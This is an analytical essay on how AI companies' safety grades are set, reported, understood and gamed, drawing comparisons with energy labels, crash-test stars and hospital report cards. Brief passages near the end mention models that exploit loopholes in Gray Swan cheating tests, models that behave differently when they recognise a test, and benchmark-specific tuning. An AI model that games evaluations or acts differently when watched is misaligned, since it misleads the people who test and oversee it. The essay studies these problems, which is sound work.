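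Suppose instead that the best company always got an A, worth 4 points, and the institute raised all the other scores in proportion. In July 2026 OpenAI would have had a B+, Google DeepMind a B and Meta a C-. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would have had a D+, xAI and DeepSeek a D-, and only Mistral would have failed. The order of the companies wouldn't change, so a customer choosing between them would learn much the same as before. But a legislator deciding whether the industry needs regulation would learn almost nothing, because every letter would stay the same even if all nine companies' scores halved.

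The weakness of a fixed standard is that someone has to decide where to set it. NHTSA can tie its stars to a chance of injury, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The institute's panel has a written scale, but its top grade depends on what seven experts consider adequate for a technology whose most dangerous forms nobody has yet managed safely. A critic can fairly ask whether any company could earn an A, though Anthropic has come close in some domains, with an A- for information sharing in December 2025 and two A- domain grades in July 2025.

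An absolute scale can also leave most of its grades unused. In July 2026 the institute gave 54 domain grades, of which 18 were Fs and none was in the A range. Six of the nine companies got an F in existential safety, so readers can't use that grade to tell those six apart.

Publishing scores against both an ideal and a peer ceiling avoids much of this. Stelling and colleagues do so, with a peer ceiling of 51%. Anthropic's 34% is two-thirds of that ceiling, and the median company's 18% is about a third. A peer ceiling is also better than grading on a curve because the leader doesn't automatically reach it. The ceiling rises whenever one company tries something better, but if no company tried anything, it would be low and the industry would look good against it.

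### Crowding at the top

Energy labels had the opposite problem from today's AI grades. The EU introduced its A to G label for refrigerators in the mid-1990s. So many models reached an A that the EU added A+ and A++ in the following decade, and A+++ at the end of 2011. In July 2012 it also banned most new refrigerators that rated below A+. The label still showed seven classes, but shoppers looking at new models could find only the top three, and A+, which sounds excellent, was the lowest of them.

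Adding grades at the top of a scale may lead people to give the ratings less weight, even though the older grades keep their meaning. Stefanie Heinzle and Rolf Wüstenhagen tested this before the energy label changed, in *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco-labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice* (2012). They asked German consumers to choose between televisions that differed in features such as price and energy rating. Some saw ratings on the A to G scale, and others saw the scale with extra classes above A. Energy efficiency mattered less to people who saw the extended scale, and price mattered more. The choices were hypothetical, but the result is plausible, because the difference between A++ and A+ looks smaller than the one between A and C.

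The EU returned to A to G energy labels in March 2021. An unchanged refrigerator could drop from A+++ to C. The 2017 law behind the new labels also tries to keep products from crowding into the top classes again. When the EU rescales a label, it has to set the classes so that no product is expected to earn an A at first and most models are not expected to reach A for at least ten years. The European Commission has to review the label again once it estimates that 30% of units sold are in class A, or half are in A and B, if it expects the technology to keep improving.

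American crash-test ratings had also bunched near the top by the late 2000s, when almost every new car earned four or five stars in the frontal test, partly because carmakers had learned to design for it. NHTSA made high ratings harder to earn from the 2011 model year. It started to count neck and thigh injuries as well as head and chest injuries, included less severe injuries, and put a dummy the size of a small woman in the passenger seat.

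It also narrowed the bands. A car with a 17% chance of injury used to earn four stars, which covered 11% to 20%. Under the new bands it gets three, even before the tougher measurements raise its estimated risk. In NHTSA's first results under the new system, only two models, a BMW and a Hyundai, earned five stars overall. The agency told buyers not to compare the new stars with the old ones.

### When an AI scale would need resetting

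Under the EU's rule, the AI Safety Index is far from needing a reset, since no company has an overall grade above C+. However, scores on some of the tests that feed into it are already clustered near the top. On Stanford's HELM Safety, three of the eight companies tested scored 0.96 or more, so if an A started at 0.9, more than 30% of the companies would have one. A rating built mainly on tests like this would already need harder questions.

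AI grades also need resetting because models become more capable, so the same precautions protect people less well over time. Refrigerators don't have this problem, and neither do cars, which are crashed into a wall at 35 miles per hour every year. The introduction to the July 2026 index describes Anthropic's Mythos system finding thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, sometimes for under $50 per run. Tests of hacking ability that were good enough for a model that could barely hack are not good enough for Mythos. The standard for an A would therefore have to rise even while every company was still getting Cs.

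Reviewers may already be raising the standard without announcing it. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+ in risk assessment between December 2025 and July 2026, although reviewers still praised parts of both companies' testing. The companies may have tested less thoroughly, or the reviewers may have expected more. The grades don't show which happened, so readers can't tell from them whether a company needs to restore testing it cut or add new tests.

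Changes to a rating scale can confuse people even when the rater makes them openly. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that the later edition had new indicators and included companies such as xAI for the first time.

A rater can measure the effect of a reset by grading some old evidence against the new standard. The EU did something similar for shoppers in the months before March 2021, when it required manufacturers to supply both the old and new energy labels with each new refrigerator. The Future of Life Institute could ask its next panel to regrade the previous edition's risk-assessment files for two or three companies. If OpenAI's December file, which earned a B, now received a C+, the drop would be due to the new standard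 rather than a change at OpenAI.

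## Presenting the rating and finding out what people take from it

Most people who come across an AI company's safety grade see it in a news story, so journalists and headline writers strongly influence what the public thinks it means. Some coverage has been accurate, but some has misrepresented grades for company conduct as claims about products.

### From scorecard to headline

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute announced the third edition of its index under a headline about companies falling short of their public commitments. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) also focused on what companies do.

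The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* covered the same grades. The newspaper wrote in the caption of its main picture that researchers had rated apps like ChatGPT and Gemini. But the grades were for the companies, and tests of their models were only part of the evidence.

The story never names the most harmful AI. A reader looking for it would probably settle on Alibaba Cloud, which came last overall in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The closest thing to a measure of harm in the index is the current harms domain, where Alibaba Cloud got a D+ and xAI, which ranked fourth overall, got the only F. That F doesn't show that xAI's products hurt the most people, because reviewers don't count victims, and a little-used chatbot can behave worse than a popular one and still do less harm.

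Other headlines describe the whole index as if it were one of its parts. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported the December grades accurately, but Fortune's headline called the project "an existential safety index", although existential safety is one of six domains. A reader who thinks existential risks are far-fetched could therefore dismiss grades that also cover whistleblowing and current harms.

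Rankings cause a different problem. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) opens by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts, as a contrast with the reports about the Minab school. It gives Anthropic's C+ two paragraphs later. But the experts had compared only nine companies, so first place means only that the other eight did worse.

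Some mistakes start with the rater's own wording. The Future of Life Institute writes in its two-page summary that no company exceeds a C- in existential safety, although the best grade in the table above is a D+. This is literally true but suggests that some company got a C-. Krishan repeated the C-, while eWeek listed the letter grades and reported the D+. The institute also announces on its website that Mistral "scored dead last on safety", which a journalist could easily take as a verdict on Mistral's models.

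### How business readers use the index

Enterprise DNA, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI, recommended the Summer 2026 index to managers choosing AI vendors. It argued that the gap between a C+ and a fail matters when AI agents handle customers or financial data, because the developer's safety culture affects the buyer. This argument is reasonable up to a point, since a vendor that hides incidents puts its customers at risk.

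But the consultancy also wrote that a C+ is not a passing grade in most academic settings, and that it means the tools businesses are adopting carry real risk. A C+ is a pass on the American scale that the institute uses. More importantly, the grade doesn't measure the risk of any tool. A company could get an F for existential safety and still sell a reliable program for sorting invoices.

Enterprise DNA also quoted the index's researchers as saying that voluntary safety measures were eroding before governments had replaced them. The wording is almost identical to Axios's summary of the report.

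eWeek gave buyers better advice. It warned that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in production, and that a strong governance score doesn't show how a model will resist attacks in a particular deployment. It told purchasing and security teams to ask vendors for:

- current test results, including independent ones where they exist
- procedures for responding to incidents
- plans for monitoring the product after release
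- explanations of any major change to safety commitments.

The index can help with the last of these, because the panel tracks such changes. For the first, a buyer needs results for the specific model. In Gray Swan's tests for cheating, for example, xAI's Grok 4.7 exploited loopholes 50.9% of the time, according to iAfrica. That was less often than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Google DeepMind has a C in the index and xAI an F. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the index's two leaders, took the top seven places. The company grade was therefore some guide to this kind of cheating, but a poor one for a buyer choosing between Google and xAI.

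### What experiments on AI labels have found

Researchers have tested several labels for AI products. A useful label should raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, which researchers call calibrating trust.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that used a real Swiss seal, the Digital Trust Label. A digital service earns the label by passing an audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The researchers interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 others, a sample that matched the Swiss census. Participants considered AI systems for three high-stakes uses (medical diagnosis, loans and hiring) and three low-stakes ones (music, route planning and price comparison).

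The label raised people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. It eased interviewees' worries about privacy more than worries about how well the AI worked. Interviewees also wanted independent auditors. But the systems were hypothetical, so the study could not show whether the extra trust was deserved.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. If the same is true of company grades, the Future of Life Institute's grades will mostly influence people who already trust the institute, and readers who regard it as a campaign group may ignore an F from its panel.

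A newer trial is a closer match for grades, which have more levels than a seal. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label that rated their trustworthiness from low to high. The label was modelled on the Nutri-Score used for food.

People trusted products with better labels more, were more willing to use them and thought they were worth more money, but their opinion of the brand didn't change. They judged products without a label about the same as products with a middling one. Developers that no index covers could therefore benefit, since readers may assume they are average. In contrast, organizations that rate AI companies usually give a low mark to a company that doesn't disclose information.

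Pfeuffer invented the products and assigned the labels herself, so her results show that people follow a label. They would presumably follow a wrong one just as readily.

OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises another experiment, in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations and could find out how good it was. Certification at first made them more trusting and less watchful, but these effects faded after they had used the system. That is reassuring for tasks where people can see the AI's mistakes, but less so for the risks that company ratings cover, because using a chatbot every day teaches people nothing about whether its developer would stop a dangerous training run.

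*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied people's choices rather than their opinions, using a simulated market for AI systems. The study varied how many systems were of poor quality and how much sellers had to disclose, then compared people's choices with those of a perfectly rational buyer. People used AI less when they lacked information about the systems, and partial disclosure showed promise for improving their decisions. This gives some support to short labels, provided that the facts on them are relevant to the choice.

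The largest of these trials tested warnings, which are closer to a bad grade than to a seal of approval. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI. A third group saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth group saw the same warning with an added statement that this harms relationships and well-being.

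The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot's moral qualities, such as its sincerity, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. A fall of 0.18 means about 57% of people who saw no label trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw the warning did.

No label reliably changed how right people thought they were, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The strongest warning may have made people slightly less sure they were in the right. The estimated drop was 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a drop of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect they cared about. But the warning clearly changed what people thought of the chatbot more than it changed what they took from the conversation. An F for a company could likewise lower the public's opinion of the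 company without changing how people use its products.

No published trial appears to have tested how people respond to the Future of Life Institute's letter grades or SaferAI's percentages. We can only guess from studies of seals, traffic-light labels and banners, all of which appeared beside the product.

### Do buyers use energy labels and crash-test stars?

Evidence from older ratings suggests that buyers use simple marks, sometimes instead of better information. In *How Consumers Respond to Product Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (2018), the economist Sébastien Houde studied what buyers respond to, using data on American refrigerator purchases. Some will pay far more for the Energy Star mark than the electricity savings are worth. Others consider electricity costs and ignore the mark, and a third group seems to ignore both.

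Relying on the mark can lose buyers money, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose electricity costs 15 cents per kWh and a refrigerator lasts 12 years. A certified model that uses 400 kWh a year saves $36 over its lifetime compared with an uncertified one that uses 420, so someone who pays $100 extra for the mark loses $64. A buyer who looks only at the mark would also see no difference between two certified models that use 300 and 400 kWh, although the first would save $180. American refrigerators also carry a label with their estimated yearly running cost, which is a better figure for these buyers to use.

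For *How Important Is Vehicle Safety in the New Vehicle Purchase Process?* (2008), Sjaan Koppel and colleagues surveyed people in Sweden and Spain about buying a new car. Respondents ranked safety factors such as Euro NCAP ratings above price and reliability, but most thought of a safe car as one with particular features, such as airbags, rather than one that had done well in a crash test. People may overstate how much they care about safety when they don't have to pay for it, so this is weaker evidence than Houde's purchase data.

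People see both ratings while they are choosing. Since September 2007, American law has required carmakers to print the government's stars on the window sticker of new cars. The buyer sees that model's stars next to the price.

People usually see an AI developer's grade when they aren't choosing an AI product. Someone who reads about the index in July and picks a chatbot in October has to remember the grade and know which company makes the chatbot, and the grade may be out of date by then. Many other people use whichever AI their employer has bought. Ratings of models, such as those from Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis, are more likely to influence a choice because businesses can consult them while comparing models.

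### Who might act on an AI company's grade

An AI company's grade may matter more to people who deal with the company than to people who use its chatbot. So far, there is little evidence that most of them act on it.

| Who | What a grade could change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Which companies they question, and about what | The institute names eleven outlets that covered the December 2025 edition |
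| Company staff | Whether they press managers to improve, or leave | Max Tegmark's claim that the index affects internal discussions |
| Legislators | What the law requires of developers | No known case of a law or vote that depended on a grade |
| Investors | Which companies they fund, and on what terms | No known case |
| Corporate buyers | Which vendor they choose | Advice from Enterprise DNA and eWeek, but no known purchase |

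The evidence is strongest for journalists, but they mainly pass the grades on. Any effect on legislators would be hard to isolate, because the institute also lobbies them. In early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state safety rules. Tegmark also uses the grades to argue for regulation. He told Kulp that he wanted "an FDA for AI", a regulator that would make companies convince experts their models are safe before selling them. A legislator who quotes the index in support of such a law may have been persuaded by the grades or may already have agreed with the campaign.

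Corporate buyers would be easier to study. A researcher could check whether companies ask about the index in their tender documents, or whether vendors with better grades win more contracts than similar vendors with worse ones. The second test would have to account for price and quality, since the index's leaders also sell some of the most capable models.

### Layouts that are harder to misread

A rater controls the table that journalists copy, though not their headlines. eWeek illustrated its story with a screenshot of the institute's scorecard. Anything a reader needs to know should therefore be inside the table, because a screenshot of it won't include a footnote or link elsewhere on the page.

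A scorecard should first state what its grades describe. A line such as "Grades for how companies manage risk, not for how safe their chatbots are" would have made the "most harmful" headline harder to write.

A rating should also show the cut-off date for its evidence. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary gives the month of publication but not the 3 June cut-off, which is on the institute's web page.

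Domain grades belong next to the overall grade, as in the institute's summary, so that a reader who cares about current harms can find that column without relying on a total that mixes in five other subjects. The web version is less helpful, because the institute advises visitors to use a desktop computer to see an overview of all the domains, and many people who follow a link from a news story will be on a phone.

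In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about labels for AI systems and found a trade-off between simplicity and complexity. One worry was that technical measures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. The labels also nudged interviewees to care more about sustainability, so what a rater displays can change what readers think is important. If a rater gives existential safety its own column but leaves out privacy, some readers will take that as advice about which matters more.

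A compact table can show the spread of a company's grades and a reason. The table below uses the institute's Summer 2026 grades and its first listed recommendation for each company.

| Company | Overall | Best domain | Worst domain | First recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Information sharing, B+ | Existential safety, D+ | Restore its earlier commitment to pause |
| OpenAI | C | Information sharing, B- | Existential safety, D+ | Stop leaders overruling its safety advisory group |
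| Google DeepMind | C | Information sharing, B- | Existential safety, D | Make clear who has the authority to halt a deployment |
| Mistral | F | Information sharing, D- | All other domains, F | Publish a full safety framework |

The reasons also make the grades easier to challenge. Mistral can't do much with an F on its own, but if the reason given is that it has no published framework, it can publish one or explain why it shouldn't have to. Each reason should link to the evidence behind it, as SaferAI's published scoring does.

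The institute gives no range of uncertainty with its scores. It could calculate one by leaving out each reviewer in turn and publishing the lowest and highest results. Suppose four reviewers give a company B-, C+, C and C- in one domain. Their average is 2.18, a C. Without the most generous reviewer it is 2.00, still a C, and without the strictest it is 2.33, a C+. The institute would then publish the grade as "C, range C to C+". This range covers only disagreement among the reviewers, not the risk that they all relied on the same wrong evidence.

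Ranges would also show which differences in rank mean little. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, 0.01 points apart, could share fifth place, so journalists would have no reason to report that one had beaten the other.

A rater could test a layout before publishing it by showing different versions to randomly chosen groups and asking questions with definite answers, such as whether the grades cover a model released in late June, or whether an F means that the company's chatbot failed a safety test. If half the readers of the existing layout answer correctly and the rater wants a new one to raise that to 60%, it needs about 390 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people for each version of their warning label, so a test of this size is feasible.

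## How rated companies respond, by improving and by gaming

AI companies have published more when raters asked them to, but there is little sign so far that ratings have made them act more safely. Four leading companies weakened an important safety promise while raters were grading them. In other industries, some carmakers, refrigerator makers and hospitals have learned to raise their grades without improving what the grades are meant to measure.

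### Did companies improve after being rated?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest record. It gives a company one point for each kind of information the company adequately discloses, up to 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the third edition with the first two.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Source of the evidence |
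|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, research by the index team on the other six |

Much of the rise in scores in 2024 came from asking companies to submit reports. The companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main model. Other points took less effort, for example when companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data. The gain was still real, because the index measures disclosure and outsiders knew more afterwards. Some companies also set up internal processes to prepare their reports.

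The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because three things changed at once. The researchers substantially revised the indicators, adding new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor their models after release. Six companies did not submit a report. The index also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and they averaged about 22 points. Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point drop.

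Some companies did become less open. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral's transparency score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. All six faced the same new indicators, so harder questions alone cannot explain why Meta lost so much more than Amazon. Mistral didn't submit a report in 2025, but that doesn't fully explain its drop, because Anthropic didn't submit one either and lost far less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

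Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have no incentive to be highly transparent. If so, a rating can lead companies to improve a very low score without giving them much reason to aim for a high one. The three highest scorers, including IBM with 95, all sell mainly to businesses.

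The AI Safety Index shows even less improvement. The average score of the eight companies in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39 points, and only Meta's score rose. Meta published a new version of its safety framework in April 2026 and did more internal and external testing of its models. But the Future of Life Institute also notes that Meta had reshuffled its leadership and that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching. Either could explain Meta's improvement without the index. SaferAI's first two rounds don't show whether ratings lead companies to improve, because SaferAI narrowed its scope between them.

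The institute's survey has had a clearer effect. Max Tegmark told Axios that companies at first had little or no interest in taking part, and that their participation now "shows that they care". Outsiders have learned something about how Meta and Google DeepMind handle whistleblowers from the survey and related documents. But the index gives credit for replying, so a company has a reason to answer even if it plans no changes.

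A researcher could check whether companies improved more on the practices the index covers than on similar ones it leaves out. If they improved only on the covered practices, the index probably had some influence, though perhaps a narrow one. If they improved equally on both, new laws or customers would be a more likely cause.

### Four companies weaken their promises to pause

By the summer of 2026, according to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to stop when a model becomes too dangerous. That should have been hard to do if public grades put companies under real pressure.

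Anthropic is the best documented case. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause.

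Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but protecting model weights from theft by hostile states, once a commitment, is now a recommendation for the industry.

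The new policy also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The Roadmap sets public goals for security and safety research. Anthropic calls these goals non-binding but promises to grade itself on them. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, the company explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it decided to go ahead with them.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. It also argued that one company might be unable to provide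 the strictest safeguards alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the change for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic had let people believe that the promise was binding, and some lost trust in the company when it dropped the promise.

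Williams and Freund came to see the new version more favourably than they had at first. They argue that Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise but use the footnote, or drop the promise and explain why. Pausing would have meant falling behind, which Anthropic thinks would be bad for safety. Using the footnote would have tempted the company to play down the extra risk from its models. They prefer open withdrawal to a promise that nobody intends to keep, and they value the Risk Reports because these also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. However, they worry that competitors will drop their own promises without publishing similar reports.

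Raters would probably give a better score to a company that left an impressive promise in place while quietly planning to use its escape clause than to one that admitted it could not keep the promise.

Other companies had been moving in the same direction. OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025, before the institute published the second edition of its index. It lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when other companies' models already create a risk, as long as the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase, OpenAI discloses the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other companies'. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier framework, and Meta had backslid on its commitments. One reviewer criticised the general rule that companies needn't be strict when their competitors aren't.

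### Why Anthropic's grade stayed at C+

Anthropic's overall grade was C+ before and after the change. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, although one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The reviewers graded Anthropic's framework as it stood in 2026 and judged it the most detailed of the nine companies'. They credited its definitions and risk tiers, the named officer responsible for the policy, and outside checks on whether the company followed its procedures. They also credited external review of Risk Reports, although Anthropic had written in February that its current models did not yet require such review. None of the four indicators in this domain measures whether a company has kept its earlier promises.

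Averaging the domains also limits how much one broken promise can lower the overall score. If Anthropic had lost two points for its framework, dropping from a B- to a D-, its overall score would have fallen from 2.66 to 2.33, which is still a C+. But Anthropic was only 0.04 short of an overall B-, so losing a quarter of a point in this domain for the retreat would have been enough to keep it from the higher grade. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened.

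The letter grade did not show the retreat, but the institute listed it among its key findings, and the press reported it.

### Designing for the test

A company games a rating when its grade goes up but its safety doesn't improve. Publicly withdrawing a promise isn't gaming, because it gives raters a reason to lower the grade.

In 2012, the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States introduced a demanding crash test. The car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph (64 km/h) with only the outer quarter of its front, on the driver's side. Carmakers strengthened their cars, and many earned a good rating. In 2016, IIHS repeated the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The crash pushed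 the RAV4's structure 13 inches (33 cm) further into the cabin on the passenger side than on the driver side.

Drivers were safer, and IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver side first if that was quicker. But buyers who chose a RAV4 for its good rating had no reason to suspect that the passenger was less well protected.

The closest equivalent in AI is training a model to do well on known benchmarks. Many safety benchmarks publish their questions, so a developer could train its model to refuse those requests and similar ones while leaving it just as helpful with dangerous requests phrased differently. Nobody appears to have shown that a company did this to improve its grade in the AI Safety Index. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, which would make the practice hard to detect.

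Companies can also write policies to match an indicator. Google DeepMind, for example, earned a higher score from SaferAI after it added manipulation to its framework. Adding a risk is a sensible first step, but the institute's staff describe the current framework's manipulation threshold as exploratory, and the score doesn't show whether the company has changed what it does.

Some companies' whistleblowing policies do not match their documented conduct. Meta's policy received quality scores that the institute considers reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. They also found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. These mismatches do not prove that any of the companies wrote its policy to please raters, since companies also have legal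 reasons to adopt one.

Signing a commitment takes even less effort. Five of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain ask whether a company has joined a reporting scheme, signed a commitment, endorsed a statement or answered the institute's survey. However, the reviewers seem to give signatures little weight, which makes the ratings harder to game than a count of signatures would be. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all signed the same Chinese safety commitments, but DeepSeek still got an F for safety frameworks. The other two got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams.

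### Detecting the test

Volkswagen went further than designing for the test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported the emissions of diesel cars they had driven on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen's cars detected laboratory tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during those tests.

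AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, even if nobody has programmed them to do so.

Developers can mislead a tester by supplying a special version of their product, as has happened on Arena, a ranking of chatbots. In April 2025 Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick model by citing its second place on Arena. The version ranked there was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one that developers could download. When Arena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. Meta had described the first version as experimental, but Arena said that the company should have made the difference clearer. Arena also tightened its rules.

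Arena measures which answers people prefer, so this case is not direct evidence about safety tests. It still matters for the AI Safety Index because the institute uses Arena to help decide which companies to include. Companies could also game safety benchmarks by submitting special versions of their models, but this has not been documented. Raters can reduce the risk by testing the model that customers get.

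### Aiming at the cut-off

In *Bunching with the Stars* (2022), the economist Sébastien Houde found that manufacturers offered many refrigerators that only just met the Energy Star requirement, and that they charged more for certified models.

From 2008, a typical refrigerator had to use at least 20% less electricity than the federal limit to earn the Energy Star label. If the limit for a given size was 500 kWh a year, a model using 400 kWh qualified and one using 405 did not. The label therefore gave a manufacturer a strong reason to cut consumption from 405 to 400 kWh, but little reason to cut it further to 350. Designing to the threshold still saved electricity if the manufacturer would otherwise have sold a 450 kWh model.

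Companies would find it hard to aim for a grade cut-off in the AI Safety Index because each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators. Meta only just reached a D+, but nothing suggests that this was deliberate. SaferAI's ratings are easier to target because it publishes its checklists. A company could read what earns 75% on a criterion and write exactly that, although no company is known to have done this.

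The cut-offs in companies' own frameworks are more worrying. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a new threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that one reason Anthropic gave for changing the policy was that this created an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway when it was unclear whether a model had reached a threshold, and there is no evidence that the company acted on the incentive.

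Vague thresholds make gaming easier. The institute's reviewers found that companies rarely give their thresholds as numbers, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model has crossed one. A company that promises stricter safeguards once a model gives "meaningful" help to an attacker also decides what counts as meaningful.

xAI's framework sets numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but it does not say which safeguards a model must have when it exceeds them. The framework therefore got only a D.

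### Changing who is counted

Hospital report cards show how being rated can change which cases people take on. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The adjustment missed some risks that surgeons could see, so doctors could still improve their figures by avoiding patients who were likely to die.

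*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states, before and after the two states introduced report cards on bypass surgery. It found that the report cards shifted bypass operations towards healthier patients. They also improved the matching of patients to hospitals, but on balance they raised costs and worsened health, especially among sicker patients, at least in the short run.

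Doctors described the same pattern. In a survey of Pennsylvania specialists that Schneider and Epstein published in 1996, 59% of cardiologists reported more difficulty finding a surgeon for severely ill patients, and 63% of heart surgeons said they were less willing to operate on them.

An AI company can similarly choose which models and risks its safety process covers. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. This is defensible, since OpenAI had already released more capable models. But if a developer decides which releases need a system card, a rater who reads only system cards will see only the releases the developer chose to document.

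The definition of harm matters as well. The institute's grading sheets show how differently companies draw the line:

| Framework | Harm that it sets out to prevent |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Large-scale harm, including more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage |
| xAI's Risk Management Framework | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage |
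| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

An attack that killed 500 people would count under the first two definitions but not under OpenAI's. Anthropic's figures match those in California's law, and the company's separate Responsible Scaling Policy covers much larger catastrophes. Companies can address smaller harms under other policies, so a high threshold is not necessarily an attempt to avoid scrutiny. Still, a rater comparing how firmly companies respond to "severe" harm has to check that the companies define it the same way.

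Companies can also change their thresholds later. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. Version 3 replaced it with a threshold for a model that could produce two years of AI progress in one. A model that could do every junior researcher's job would have met the old threshold but might not meet the new one. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now consider such risks unlikely to be catastrophic.

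Finally, companies can choose what to disclose, which is well documented. Developers have kept their models out of MLCommons' published results, and OpenAI controls when its outside testers may publish. This doesn't show that a company had bad results to hide, but some of the evidence behind a grade has been selected in this way.

### Unannounced tests and fresh questions

The Volkswagen case suggests that the simplest defence is to test the product in ways its maker has not prepared for. The researchers in West Virginia only had to measure the cars on real roads, and didn't need to find the software. Raters of AI models can do something similar by buying access through an ordinary customer account, testing at random times after release and comparing the results with those the company published. Arena's comparison of two versions of Llama 4 worked in much the same way.

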